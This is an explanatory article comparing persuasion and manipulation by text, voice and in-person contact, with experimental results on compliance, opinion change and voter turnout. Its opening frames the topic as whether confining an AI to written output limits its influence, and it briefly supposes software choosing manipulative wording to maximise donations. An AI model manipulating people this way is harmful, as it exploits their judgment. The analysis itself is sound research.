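# Persuasion and manipulation through text, compared with voice and face-to-face contact

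## Text, persuasion and manipulation defined

Text-only communication is an exchange in which the parties receive only written words from each other, as in email, text messages, instant messaging or chat with a bot. People use it to ask for favours, argue about politics and make friends, and some lose their savings through it. By the early 1970s, psychologists were already comparing conversations held by teletype with conversations held by voice alone or in person. How much someone can change what others believe or do through writing alone now matters for a newer reason, which is that the other party may be a program. Confining an AI system to written output protects the people who deal with it only to the extent that writing is a weak means of influence.

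### What each channel carries

A channel is the means by which a message travels: text, voice, video or physical presence. Channels differ most obviously in the nonverbal cues they carry, meaning what a voice, face or body conveys beyond the words, such as tone, hesitation, expression and age. Whittaker, in *Theories and Methods in Mediated Communication*, sorted technologies by whether they carry pictures as well as language and whether the other party can respond at once. A fuller comparison of five common channels also includes tone, presence and the record each leaves.

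| Channel | Words | Tone of voice | Face | Physical presence | Speed of reply | Lasting record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes | No | No | No | Minutes to days | Yes |
| Instant messaging | Yes | No | No | No | Seconds to hours | Yes |
| Phone | Yes | Yes | No | No | Immediate | Only if someone records it |
| Video call | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Immediate, apart from any lag | Only if someone records it |
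| Face-to-face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Immediate | Only if someone records it |

Speed of reply affects how efficiently people communicate. Whittaker describes an experiment by Oviatt and Cohen (1991) in which experts explained to novices how to assemble a toy water pump. Pairs who typed took 3.6 times as long as pairs who spoke. The typing novices gave far fewer of the small signals ("mm", "which one?") that a speaker uses to decide whether to go on or stop, so the experts explained too much. Throughput, the amount of written content a persuader produces in a given time, is low for people because they type slowly, but it can be higher for a program.

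The lasting record can help either the reader or the writer. A reader can reread a message, look something up or show the message to a sceptical friend. The writer can revise the message before sending it, and quote the reader's words back a month later.

### Two theories that ranked text low

In their 1976 theory of social presence, Short, Williams and Christie argued that channels differ in how strongly each party senses the other as a person with goals, attitudes and motives. They ranked face-to-face contact and video high in presence because gaze and facial expression reveal these qualities, and they ranked text lowest. They expected low presence to change both the course and the result of any task that depends on the people involved, such as a negotiation.

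Media richness theory came from the study of organisations. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, defined richness as the ability of information to change understanding within a given time. They ranked face-to-face contact first, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents, and lastly tables of numbers. They chose this order because richer media allow immediate feedback, more cues, messages suited to the person and the full variety of natural language.

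Neither theory is quite a theory of persuasion, so their low ranking of text doesn't necessarily mean that text persuades badly. Daft and Lengel were writing about managers with unclear problems, such as whether to acquire another company, where nobody yet knows which questions to ask. They thought lean media were perfectly effective for messages that both sides already understand, and a request like "please send me £200" is easy to understand.

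The theory also did poorly when its own predictions were tested. *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media* describes an experiment in which two-person teams made decisions over channels of differing richness. The participants noticed the differences, but matching a richer channel to a more ambiguous task did not improve the quality of their decisions, the time they took, their movement towards consensus or their satisfaction. Channels with fewer cues slowed the teams down, and more so on the less ambiguous task, which is roughly the reverse of what one would expect if such channels suited clear problems.

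Social presence theory has better support, at least for feelings. Whittaker reports that groups who talked over video liked one another more, and thought one another more intelligent, than groups who had only sound. Short studied outcomes, using role-played industrial disputes in which one side always had the objectively stronger case, though the players didn't know this. That side won more often when the players could only hear each other. Voice-only talks also ended in deadlock more often, while people who met in person tended to compromise. The players spoke, so the finding may not apply to typing, but it suggests that hiding people's faces can reduce the influences that compete with a good argument without weakening the argument itself.

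In *Virtual collaboration*, Wainfan and Davis (2004) reviewed more than 40 years of research and concluded that typed communication reduces status effects, domination by some group members, and consensus. Persuaders who rely on rank or a forceful manner lose some of their influence in writing, but those who rely on evidence may not.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Philosophers often use the phrase "rational persuasion" only for the fair kind, in which one person gives another reasons they can assess. Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Coercion leaves people's judgment intact but removes their acceptable alternatives, through a threat or penalty so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a sensible person to resist it.

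Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion, then surveys decades of disagreement about what it is.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which steers people in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Framing is an example. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90 per cent survival rate than if the surgeon mentions a 10 per cent fatality rate. The figures are equivalent, the patient does not notice the steering, and the framing works as well in a leaflet as in conversation. But nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are obvious, and most people would call them manipulative. Some philosophers answer that the intention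 stays hidden, as when Iago poses as Othello's friend. Yet a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing. A defender of the hidden-influence account can accept that such open pressure is not manipulation, because people can weigh pressure they recognise, and those who give in to it have simply yielded to a bad reason.

Others treat manipulation as trickery. Noggle (1996) holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet: a belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. A manipulator tries to make another person's fall short. This covers lies, and also true statements that stir up more fear or guilt than the facts warrant. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but argues that it fails. Supporters of the account disagree about whose standard counts. Someone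 who sincerely recommends a useless cure may be manipulating by an objective standard, but not by his own. The persuader's own standard is hard to apply to chatbots, because it is not obvious what it would mean for a program to regard a claim as false. Klenk (2022) avoids part of this difficulty by treating manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the influencer picks a method without regard to whether it reveals any reason for the target to do as the influencer wishes. Software that sends whatever wording brings in the most donations would come close to that description even if its messages contained no lies.

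The pressure account starts from cases of manipulation that involve no trickery. Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986) imagine a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would have been awkward but far from impossible, and they place manipulation between giving someone reasons and forcing them to act. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate, since pure misdirection puts no pressure on anybody.

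Rudinow (1978) held that people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that this doesn't explain what the two kinds have in common, and some philosophers have concluded that no strict definition will cover all the cases. The loose definition is still the most useful for judging actual messages, because a fraudster's email may combine lies, appeals to guilt and flattery in the same paragraph. By that definition, manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or putting pressure on them, instead of giving them reasons they could assess. Whether a given case is wrong is a separate question. Many philosophers would excuse someone who manipulates a friend into staying away from an abusive partner, though they would think an honest approach better.

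### One request, four ways

Suppose that Owen emails Ruth, a former colleague, to ask for £200.

- **An honest reason.** Owen writes that his boiler has failed, that the repair costs £200 and that he gets paid on the 28th. All of it is true. Ruth can ask for the plumber's quote, recall whether he repaid her last time, and decide. This is rational persuasion.
- **A false claim.** Owen sends the same email, word for word, but his boiler works and he wants the money for a bet. He is deceiving Ruth, and both the hidden-influence and the trickery accounts count it as manipulation. Nothing on her screen differs from the honest email. What she does have is a fact-checkable claim, a statement of fact that someone could verify, whether it is true or false.
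- **Induced guilt.** Owen leaves out the boiler. He reminds Ruth that he covered her shifts all through her father's illness, says he never asked for anything in return, and adds that he supposes he will now find out what it was worth. Every word may be true, and Ruth sees exactly what he is up to. On the pressure account he is manipulating her, because saying no now has a price. On the hidden-influence account he is not. On the trickery account it depends on whether the guilt is out of proportion to what she owes him.
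- **A threat.** Owen has screenshots of Ruth mocking her manager, and will forward them on Friday unless the money arrives. There is no trick, and Ruth understands her position perfectly. If she cannot afford to lose her job, this is coercion. If she handed in her notice last week, the same words amount to a feeble sort of pressure.

All four can be sent by email. The guilt message probably loses the most force that way, because Owen cannot watch Ruth's face or let a silence drag on, and she can close the email and do something else. The lie may lose none, and Owen does not have to keep his voice steady.

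### What experiments measure

Researchers who test persuasion look at different results, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

Attitude change is a shift in a stated opinion, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 100 that people fill in before and after a message. Compliance is doing what someone asks, whether or not one's opinion changes. A person can send money while thinking less of whoever asked for it, or agree with a charity's appeal and give nothing. Trust is the willingness to rely on what another party says or will do. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate their trust or by seeing whether they will risk money on the other party's word.

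Attitude change, compliance and trust depend on different things, so a channel can be weak for one and strong for another. Content alone can change an opinion, and writing preserves content. Compliance depends partly on how unpleasant it is to refuse, and ignoring an email is much less unpleasant than disappointing someone face to face. Trust requires judging the other party, and a reader has little besides the words to go on. The finding that people agree more often to requests made in person is therefore compatible with the finding that chatbots out-argue people in typed conversation. For attitude change alone, Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, found no overall advantage for live, video, audio, printed or computer-mediated messages. They interpret the research as showing that the channel affects attitudes indirectly, for instance through how much attention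 the audience pays to the speaker.

Experimenters usually state the size of an effect in percentage points (pp), each being one point on a 0 to 100 scale, as a difference from a control group. Take an invented experiment on the four-day working week. A researcher assigns 1,000 people at random to two groups of 500. One group chats with a bot that argues in favour. The other has a control conversation, a chat on an unrelated subject (gardening, say) that isolates the effect of the persuasion. Average support runs as follows:

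| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 48 | 59 | +11 |
| Control conversation | 48 | 50 | +2 |

The effect is the first change minus the second: (59 − 48) − (50 − 48) = 9 pp. Reporting 11 pp would attribute to the bot 2 points of change that occurred without it, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time or because of that day's news. Random assignment should make the groups' starting averages close, so comparing only the final scores (59 and 50) gives nearly the same answer in a real experiment. It gives exactly the same answer here because both groups start at 48.

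Compliance effects are measured the same way, using shares of people instead of scores. If 30 per cent of the persuaded group and 22 per cent of the control group sign a petition, the effect is 8 pp. A press release could accurately call this a 36 per cent rise, which sounds much larger. An 8 pp effect on signatures is also not comparable with a 9 pp effect on opinion, because the first is a difference in how many people acted and the second is an average of how far people's opinions moved.

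To compare channels, a researcher needs a text group and a voice group who receive the same arguments, each with a suitable control. Otherwise the effect of a better script can be mistaken for an effect of the channel. Average shifts also don't show how many people changed their views. An average of 9 points could mean that everyone shifted by 9, or that 18% of people shifted by 50 and the rest didn't shift at all.

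## Why written requests are easier to refuse

If a student you have never met stops you outside the library to ask for ten minutes of your time, you can hardly fail to notice her. You can see that she is about twenty, is carrying a stack of questionnaires and looks slightly embarrassed, and within a few seconds you decide that she is probably genuine. You may feel a little sorry for her. If you still don't want to help, you have to say so while she stands there.

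An email from the same student might sit unread under forty others. If you do open it, you know that anyone could have written it, and if you suspect a trick, you are unlikely to feel much sympathy. You can also refuse by simply not replying. Writing therefore makes a stranger's request less likely to be noticed, trusted or met with empathy, and less awkward to refuse. It matters which of these effects is largest, because someone whose only problem is unopened emails may do quite well with the people who read them.

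### Where the figure of 34 times comes from

The claim that a request made in person is 34 times as effective as an emailed one comes from *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016). In the first of its two experiments, 45 students each asked ten strangers at their university to fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire for no pay. Twenty-six students approached people on campus with paper copies, and the other 19 used their own university accounts to email addresses in the university directory. Both groups followed nearly the same script, but the students who emailed had to mention that they were fellow students, which passers-by could see for themselves.

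Students who asked ten people in person got an average of 7.15 to agree, while those who asked ten by email got 0.21, a ratio of 34 to 1. In total, about 186 of 260 people agreed on campus and 4 of 190 agreed by email. The ratio isn't very stable because only four people agreed by email. Four more would have halved it to 17 to 1, but the practical lesson would still have been that cold emails from students hardly work at all.

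The ratio also treats unopened emails as refusals, because the researchers counted an email as successful only if the recipient completed the online questionnaire. Students asking in person could choose people who looked friendly, which isn't possible when picking names from a directory. They approached slightly more women than the campus population would predict, but women were no more likely to agree than men. Towards the end of the study, the university's ethics board asked the researchers to stop collecting data because it feared that students were spamming one another, so some recipients may have seen the emails as spam.

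Requesters made similar predictions whether they were going to ask in person or by email. Before asking anyone, the in-person group on campus predicted that 5.08 people out of ten would agree, and the email group predicted 5.53. The in-person group underestimated how many would agree, while the email group greatly overestimated it.

### Once people are already responding

Roghanizad and Bohns's second experiment removed most of the problem of unread emails. Sixty new requesters asked people to correct the grammar in a document for free. These people had already agreed to fill in a one-page questionnaire for a dollar. In-person requesters approached every sixth passer-by on campus until seven had accepted the paid task. Email requesters wrote to students who had registered for the paid task earlier, and only students who completed it were counted. An average of 5.43 out of seven people agreed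 to the free favour in person, compared with 2.43 out of seven by email, a ratio of about 2.2.

The fall in the ratio from 34 to 2.2 suggests that most of the original multiple came from people who never engaged with the email, though the channel still made a large difference to those who did. The gap in percentage points shrank much less, from about 69 to about 43, because a ratio, unlike a difference, becomes very large when the smaller number is close to zero. The favour and the payment also changed between the experiments, so engagement may not explain the whole fall.

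The email half of the second experiment is also weaker than it looks. To satisfy the ethics board, a university technician sent all 210 emails in one batch from a made-up address, so the requesters never wrote to anyone. Only 44 recipients, about a fifth, completed the paid questionnaire, and they may have been unusually obliging. Requesters on campus also replaced anyone who turned down the paid task, so their sample may be skewed in the same way. Each campus requester had asked seven people, so the researchers matched this by drawing 30 sets of seven at random from the 44, returning each person to the pool after every draw. This repeated the same answers without adding information, and the email result still amounts to about a third of 44 people saying yes. The researchers report that the 44 on their own support the same conclusions. All the participants were students at one university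 and the favours were small, so the exact ratio probably won't carry over to other people or to bigger requests.

The paid questionnaire let the researchers ask people why they had agreed or refused, which they could not do with strangers who ignored an email. People trusted the requester more in person (an average rating of 5.66) than by email (4.37), and felt more empathy (4.63 against 3.96). Requesters did not predict either difference. A statistical analysis suggested that because requesters misjudged how far people would trust an email, they also misjudged how much empathy it would arouse, and therefore how many people would agree. Roghanizad and Bohns call this explanation somewhat exploratory and ask for replications.

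In the paper, people who received the request said that refusing was more uncomfortable in person (3.35) than by email (2.98). Requesters had expected an even bigger gap (3.59 against 2.49), so discomfort at refusing cannot explain why they thought email would work as well as asking in person. It may still partly explain why email worked worse, because a difference can affect what people do even when requesters correctly foresee it.

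### Saying yes and doing it

In *The Effect of Communication Channels on Promise-Making and Promise-Keeping*, Conrads and Reggiani (2014) almost entirely avoided the problem of requests going unread in an inbox by asking people who were already taking part in an experiment. The 242 students had just finished that unrelated experiment when they were asked to complete a five-minute, unpaid survey at home within the next day. A research assistant asked some of them in person and others over a voice call. The rest read the request on a screen, either in the laboratory or at home. The wording was practically identical throughout.

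The table shows their results alongside those of the two experiments above. The rows for deeds cover everyone who received the request, including those who had refused to promise.

| Experiment and outcome | In person | Voice call | In writing | In person divided by writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roghanizad and Bohns, strangers approached cold: agreed | 72% | – | 2% | 34 |
| Roghanizad and Bohns, people already doing a paid task: agreed | 78% | – | 35% | 2.2 |
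| Conrads and Reggiani, laboratory screen: promised | 88% | 85% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Conrads and Reggiani, screen at home: promised | 88% | 85% | 53% | 1.7 |
| Conrads and Reggiani, laboratory screen: did the survey | 32% | 43% | 27% | 1.2 |
| Conrads and Reggiani, screen at home: did the survey | 32% | 43% | 19% | 1.6 |

Talking to people produced far more promises, but those who promised in person were no more likely to keep them. Only 36 per cent did the survey, the same share as among those who had promised from home, compared with 40 per cent for the laboratory screen and 51 per cent for the voice call. These differences were not statistically significant. With about sixty people in each group, the remaining gap in completed surveys, between 32 and 19 per cent, could easily be chance too.

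Some people who agree to a request in person seem to do so only to escape an uncomfortable moment. Asking in person is therefore less useful when the favour is due later, after the asker has gone. This matters little when the person can act on the spot, for instance by handing over cash on the doorstep.

In *People are more likely to promise to help you*, their LSE summary of the experiment, the researchers argue that whether the exchange is live matters more than whether the words are spoken or written. This is plausible, but the experiment could not show it, because both spoken versions were live and neither written version was. We don't know how people would have responded if the assistant had typed the request in a live chat. People who have opened a chat have also already given it their attention, so reports of chatbots raising donations do not conflict with a 2 per cent response to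 cold email.

### Getting people to vote

Elections allow much larger tests than studies that rely on students and questionnaires. Campaigns in the United States urge millions of people to vote, using every available channel. Official records show who voted, so researchers can compare turnout among the people contacted with turnout in a control group, without relying on self-reports.

Haenschen, Mann and DeMora tested text messages in an experiment with roughly 7.1 million people during the 2018 midterm elections, working with Vote.org, a non-profit that registers and mobilises voters. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters for every thousand people, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). Haenschen described it as the largest published experiment of its kind. Texts that only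 urged people to vote early led them to vote sooner but did not raise turnout.

The effect is so small partly because some texts probably never reached the right person. VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* collects the evaluation memos for what appears to be the same programme, and the average effect in them is 0.26 points. That rises to 0.42 when the analysts exclude doubtful phone numbers and the texts about early voting. Texting had no effect among people who were already likely to vote.

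The memos also suggest that writing can apply a little social pressure. One version of the text thanked people for being registered and reminded them that their ballot is secret but whether they vote is public record. It raised turnout by 0.50 points. The organisation's usual message, tested alongside it, raised turnout by 0.11 points, which the analysts could not distinguish from zero. But when they repeated the comparison in a run-off election in Mississippi, the two wordings did equally well.

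The numbers differ only slightly in other countries and among other voters. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (2024), a nationwide experiment in Finland, found that text reminders raised turnout among people aged 18 to 29 by about 0.9 percentage points.

Researchers have for years ranked door-to-door canvassing first for raising turnout, but the ranking of phone calls depends on the kind of call. Northeastern Global News groups direct and recorded calls together among the less personal methods, which are less effective than canvassing. Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, summarise two decades of experiments in which both canvassing and staffed phone banks raised turnout substantially. They add that real conversations, in person or by phone, tend to beat recorded messages and mass emails, and that methods which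 are easy to scale up usually add less than one percentage point. What matters seems to be whether people talk to a person or receive a broadcast, which is close to what Conrads and Reggiani suspected about live exchanges.

Canvassing has not come out clearly ahead in every experiment. Shaw, Dun and Heise compared texts, visits, post and phone calls in three contested California districts in 2018, among evangelical Christians who vote some of the time. Texting significantly raised turnout, and so did every other kind of contact when followed by a text in late October. One experiment on a narrow group of voters doesn't overturn the ranking, but it suggests that a well-timed reminder can be enough for people who already have some intention to act.

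Texting is also cheap. The VoteAmerica memos estimate that each extra vote cost about $86, or $27 when the text was a late reminder of when and where to vote. They also estimate that the programme brought out 17,586 people who would not otherwise have voted. A method that changes the behaviour of one person in four hundred is still useful to someone who can contact millions.

### When the sender is a friend

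All those texts came from organisations. Schein and colleagues studied texts from people the recipient knew. Their data came from Outvote, an app through which users queued up contacts from their own phones and texted them reminders to vote in the 2018 midterms. In queues of five or more, each contact had a 5 per cent chance of being skipped by the app. The skipped contacts formed an imperfect control group, since users often gave up before the end of a long queue and sometimes went back to text somebody the app had skipped.

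The researchers focused on 27,464 people whose voting records they could match reliably and who were reasonably near the front of a queue. Turnout was 78.88 per cent among those the app did not skip and 75.86 per cent among those it skipped, a difference of 3.02 points. But only 43 per cent of the people it did not skip received a text, and 17 per cent of the skipped people received one anyway, so skipping changed whether a text arrived for only about a quarter of them. If the whole difference in turnout came from that quarter, the effect of a text on them was 3.02 divided by 0.2543, or 11.9 points. Adjusting for age, past voting and dozens of other characteristics reduced the estimate to 8.3 points.

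Schein and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments that found an average effect of 0.44 points for texts from organisations. That average covers everyone on a campaign's list, whereas the 8.3-point figure covers only people who got a text because the app let it through. The comparable figure for everyone Outvote did not skip, whether or not they were texted, is 2.1 points. This is nearly five times the organisations' average, even though most of these people never heard from their friend.

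The Columbia Data Science Institute, where several of the researchers worked, said the effect was equivalent to that of door-to-door canvassing. *New Studies Show the Impact Texting Can Have on Voter Turnout*, in Campaigns and Elections, reported that some people were sceptical of the number. There is room for scepticism, because the control group contained only 1,454 people and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 15.3 points. A true effect of two or three points would fit the data. But even the bottom of the range is well above the usual effect of texts from strangers.

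About 98 per cent of the messages used the app's stock wording or a slight variation on it, so better writing can't be the reason. The most common message simply said that the sender was reminding all their friends to vote and gave a link for finding a polling place. An organisation could have sent nearly the same words. The most likely explanation is that the recipient knows the sender. A familiar name at the top of the screen gets the message opened and shows who is writing. The recipient may also care about the sender and will probably see them again, which makes the text a little harder to ignore. What the recipient remembers about the sender can thus make up for much of what writing leaves out.

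Schein and colleagues suggest similar possible explanations: the appeals were personal, the recipients knew the sender, and friends apply social pressure. They did not test these against each other. No one randomly assigned voters to hear from either a friend or an organisation, so part of the gap may come from differences between Outvote users' friends and the people on Vote.org's list. In small email trials cited in the same paper, though, appeals from friends also raised turnout, while mass emails tend not to.

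The channel still matters when people ask friends for help. Roghanizad and Bohns returned to the subject in 2022 with experiments involving 490 people asking for help and 1,490 people responding. Reynolds (2022), in *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email*, describes one experiment in which each participant used a set script to ask five friends to proofread half a page of text. They asked in person, by video or voice call, or by recorded video or voice message. Asking in person worked significantly better than any other method. In a second experiment, email did significantly worse than either voice or video calls.

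*For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* reports no clear benefit of video over sound alone, so voice seems to account for much of the advantage that calls have over email. The experiments did not settle why physical presence should add to that advantage. Bohns thinks that people agree to things they would rather not do because they feel bad saying no in the moment. Roghanizad had earlier given a different reason in an interview for Scientific American's *In-Person Requests Are More Effective Than Electronic Ones*, suggesting that a friend who comes in person must either be in serious need or respect you enough to make the trip. On that view, the visit is itself evidence about the request, so an email would seem less urgent even to someone who believed it.

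People still make requests in writing. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary of research by Roghanizad and Turetken (2024), people emailed friends because it was convenient, and they were largely unaware of how much less persuasive email would be. They emailed strangers to avoid the embarrassment of asking face to face, an embarrassment the researchers consider unfounded.

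## Reading an argument compared with hearing or watching it

Writing is generally better at changing opinions than at getting people to do favours, as might be expected, since an argument doesn't put people under the same immediate pressure as a request. But a lot depends on how difficult the argument is and who is making it.

Psychologists have compared written and spoken arguments since the 1930s, and by the end of the 1960s their results looked contradictory. Chaiken (1975), in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, explains that people understood written material better than spoken material, yet reviewers of the research believed that speech was more persuasive. Chaiken thought the evidence for speech was weaker than the reviewers implied. In a 1934 experiment by Wilke, for example, students' opinions on war, birth control and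 other subjects moved most after a live speech, less after a speech over a loudspeaker, and least after a printed version, but none of the average shifts was statistically reliable.

The psychologist William McGuire reconciled the two findings by splitting persuasion into steps. People have to take in an argument before they can accept it, so the chance of convincing someone is roughly the chance that they take it in multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. Suppose 90 per cent of people can follow an easy argument in any channel, and it convinces 50 per cent of the readers who follow it and 60 per cent of the viewers who do. Text then convinces 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent of people, and video convinces 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent. If only 80 per cent of readers and 50 per cent of viewers can follow a harder argument, and the acceptance rates stay the same, text convinces 40 per cent and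 video 30 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how text can become more persuasive than video when only the difficulty of the argument changes.

### Time to reread

Chaiken tested this idea on 252 psychology students at the University of Massachusetts, who thought they were evaluating a training programme for law students. They learned about a company that had failed to pay its workers a Christmas bonus, then read, heard or watched a law student argue for about seven minutes that the company owed them nothing. The argument had an easy and a difficult version, which made the same points. Sentences averaged about 20 words in the easy version and about 30 in the difficult one, which also used harder words, such as "wage accretion" instead of "wage increase". Another 47 students gave their opinions after reading only the background to the dispute.

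The table shows how far each group's average opinion differed from this control group's, in points on a 15-point scale.

| Version of the argument | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Difficult | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

Video was most persuasive for the easy version of the message, and text for the difficult one. One step on this scale equals about 7 points on a 0-to-100 scale, so the largest effects are around 34 points. Few persuaders could expect effects that large on a subject people care about. These students had never heard of the dispute, had nothing at stake, and gave their opinions right after the message.

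The overall pattern was very unlikely to be chance, but the evidence for some of the individual gaps is weaker. Each figure in the table comes from 42 students. Text's lead over audio for the difficult argument passed Chaiken's strict test, but no other difference between channels did, including video's lead over text for the easy argument.

Readers had the same seven minutes as listeners and viewers to get through about 955 words. That is about 136 words a minute, well below most adults' reading speed, so they had time to reread anything they had missed. As a result, they remembered more, recalling on average 2.37 of the three arguments, against 1.98 for listeners and 1.92 for viewers. They also reported less distraction. The difficult wording reduced comprehension among listeners and viewers but made little difference to readers.

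Better understanding doesn't explain every result in the table. Readers of the difficult version changed their opinions more than readers of the easy one, although they understood the argument no better. The difference may be due to chance, or the long words may have impressed people who had time to work them out.

The students also rated how pleasant the experience had been, and these ratings predicted opinion change about as well as their memory of the arguments did. Difficult material was especially unpleasant to listen to or watch, so text may have an advantage partly because it irritates people less when the material is difficult. But the students rated the experience after giving their opinions, so some may have remembered it as more pleasant because they agreed with the message.

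Chaiken and her supervisor, Eagly, published an article in 1976 with the same design and pattern of results, and it became the standard reference. Stiff and Mongeau likewise attribute the advantage of text for difficult messages to rereading. They cite Braverman (2008), who found that informational messages worked better in writing, while personal testimonials worked better as audio because the voice conveyed emotion.

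In *Modality of Communication and Recall of Health-Related Information*, Corston and Colman gave 108 students the same health warning as print, as an audio recording or as a video of someone speaking. Students remembered the warning better from print or audio than from video. They couldn't reread the audio either, so the ability to reread print can't be the only reason people take in less from video. Seeing the speaker's face seems to take some attention away from the words.

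Some people also get less from text than others do. Stiff and Mongeau describe research by Grabe and colleagues (2009) in which people who had not gone beyond high school remembered more from television news than from written news, while people with advanced degrees remembered more from writing. In *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention*, a Dutch trial of an online programme to prevent obesity, however, the results did not depend on education. Both versions led people to eat less than a control group did, but only the video version also lowered their body mass index.

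### Attention to the speaker

Video can still be more persuasive than text because it shows people who is talking. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes two ways a message can change an attitude. On the central route, according to *Central and Peripheral Routes*, people think hard about the information they feel matters most. On the peripheral route, they rely on surface cues, such as whether the speaker is attractive or sounds like an expert. People are more likely to take the central route when they care about the subject and have the time and attention to think about it. A voice or face supplies more surface cues and competes for the attention needed for careful thought.

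Chaiken and Eagly (1983) gave students a persuasive message from a likable or unlikable speaker in print, on audiotape or on videotape. Skalski and Tamborini (2005), in *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion*, report that the likable speaker persuaded more people on tape than in print, while the unlikable speaker did better in print. They adapted the procedure for their own experiment, in which the speaker was a university administrator who had recently changed jobs. Participants first read a background interview in which he either praised his new university and its students or complained about them. He then gave a speech of about 700 words in favour of switching to trimesters.

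Skalski and Tamborini's account of Chaiken and Eagly's 1983 results groups audio with video, whereas Stiff and Mongeau's groups it with print. The first account fits the theory better, since a voice reveals a good deal about a person. Skalski and Tamborini also point out that Chaiken and Eagly never directly measured how much attention people paid to the speaker, so their explanation is an inference from the pattern of opinions.

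Stiff and Mongeau report two experiments from the 1970s that suggest the same thing about trust. Live and video messages drew more attention to the speaker than written ones did, which helped speakers who seemed trustworthy and harmed those who did not.

The best-known political example is the 1960 debate between Kennedy and Nixon. Radio listeners supposedly thought Nixon had won, and television viewers preferred Kennedy. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* cites later work by Druckman, who found that people who watched the debate relied more on the candidates' personal traits than people who only listened to it did.

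However, not every visible or audible cue changes opinions. In Chaiken's 1975 experiment, an actor delivered the law student's argument either confidently or hesitantly. Listeners and viewers easily noticed the difference, but their opinions moved only slightly more after the confident performance, and that gap could well have been due to chance. People seem to have found the hesitant speaker less impressive but his argument about as persuasive.

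Text makes it easier to think carefully about an argument, but readers who have no reason to do so may still be swayed by its source. Chaiken (1980) had students read messages that contained either more or fewer arguments and came from either a likable or an unlikable person. Students with a stake in the issue responded to the number of arguments and not to likability, while those with little at stake did the reverse.

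The experiments with fixed messages therefore give text an advantage in some conditions and a disadvantage in others.

| What varies | Text changes more opinions | Text changes fewer opinions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the argument | Difficult | Easy | Audio and video |
| Likability of the speaker | Unlikable | Likable | Video, and probably audio |
| Trustworthiness of the speaker | Untrustworthy | Trustworthy | Video and live speech |
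| Type of message | Information | Personal testimonial | Audio |

An unpleasant person with a complicated case should put it in writing. So, less happily, should someone whom people would distrust on sight.

### Believing a video and agreeing with it

Most of these experiments used a single message and no more than a few hundred students. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two larger experiments, with 7,609 Americans and 72 video clips in total. The first used 48 political adverts on subjects such as healthcare and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 widely viewed YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each clip, participants were randomly assigned to watch it, read a detailed transcript that also described the important images, or receive nothing.

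The researchers asked separately whether people believed that an event had happened and whether they agreed with the message, two judgments that can differ. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public colleges, for instance, participants rated how sure they were that he had really said it, and then how much they agreed that public colleges should be free.

Wittenberg and colleagues report their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD would be 2.5 points.

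| Outcome | Political adverts | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video over text | 0.26 SD | 0.28 SD |
| Agreement with the message: text over nothing | 0.07 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Agreement with the message: video over text | 0.08 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Willingness to share the message: video over text | 0.08 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Interest in learning more: video over text | 0.01 SD | 0.01 SD |

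Video made people noticeably more confident than a transcript did that something had happened, which is reasonable, because readers of a transcript have to trust whoever typed it. Video had much less effect on whether people agreed with what was said. Across all 72 clips, its largest estimated advantage for agreement was smaller than its smallest for belief. The results varied little with age, party or political knowledge.

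Video adds only 2 or 3 points of agreement on the imaginary scale above, but that is large relative to the effect of text alone. The political adverts moved people by 0.07 SD as transcripts and by about 0.15 SD as videos, so video roughly doubled a very small effect. A campaign choosing between a video and its transcript should probably choose the video.

Few campaigns have to choose between a video and its transcript, since they can write an article or a letter instead. Wittenberg and colleagues think that writing composed for readers may be more persuasive than a transcript, in which case their experiments overstate the advantage of video. The experiments could also understate it, because participants had to pass a check that they could and would watch a clip, and then had to watch or read whatever the researchers assigned them. People scrolling through their phones may stop for a video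 and skip the text. The researchers also measured opinions immediately, so the small difference may have faded soon afterwards.

### Arguing back and forth

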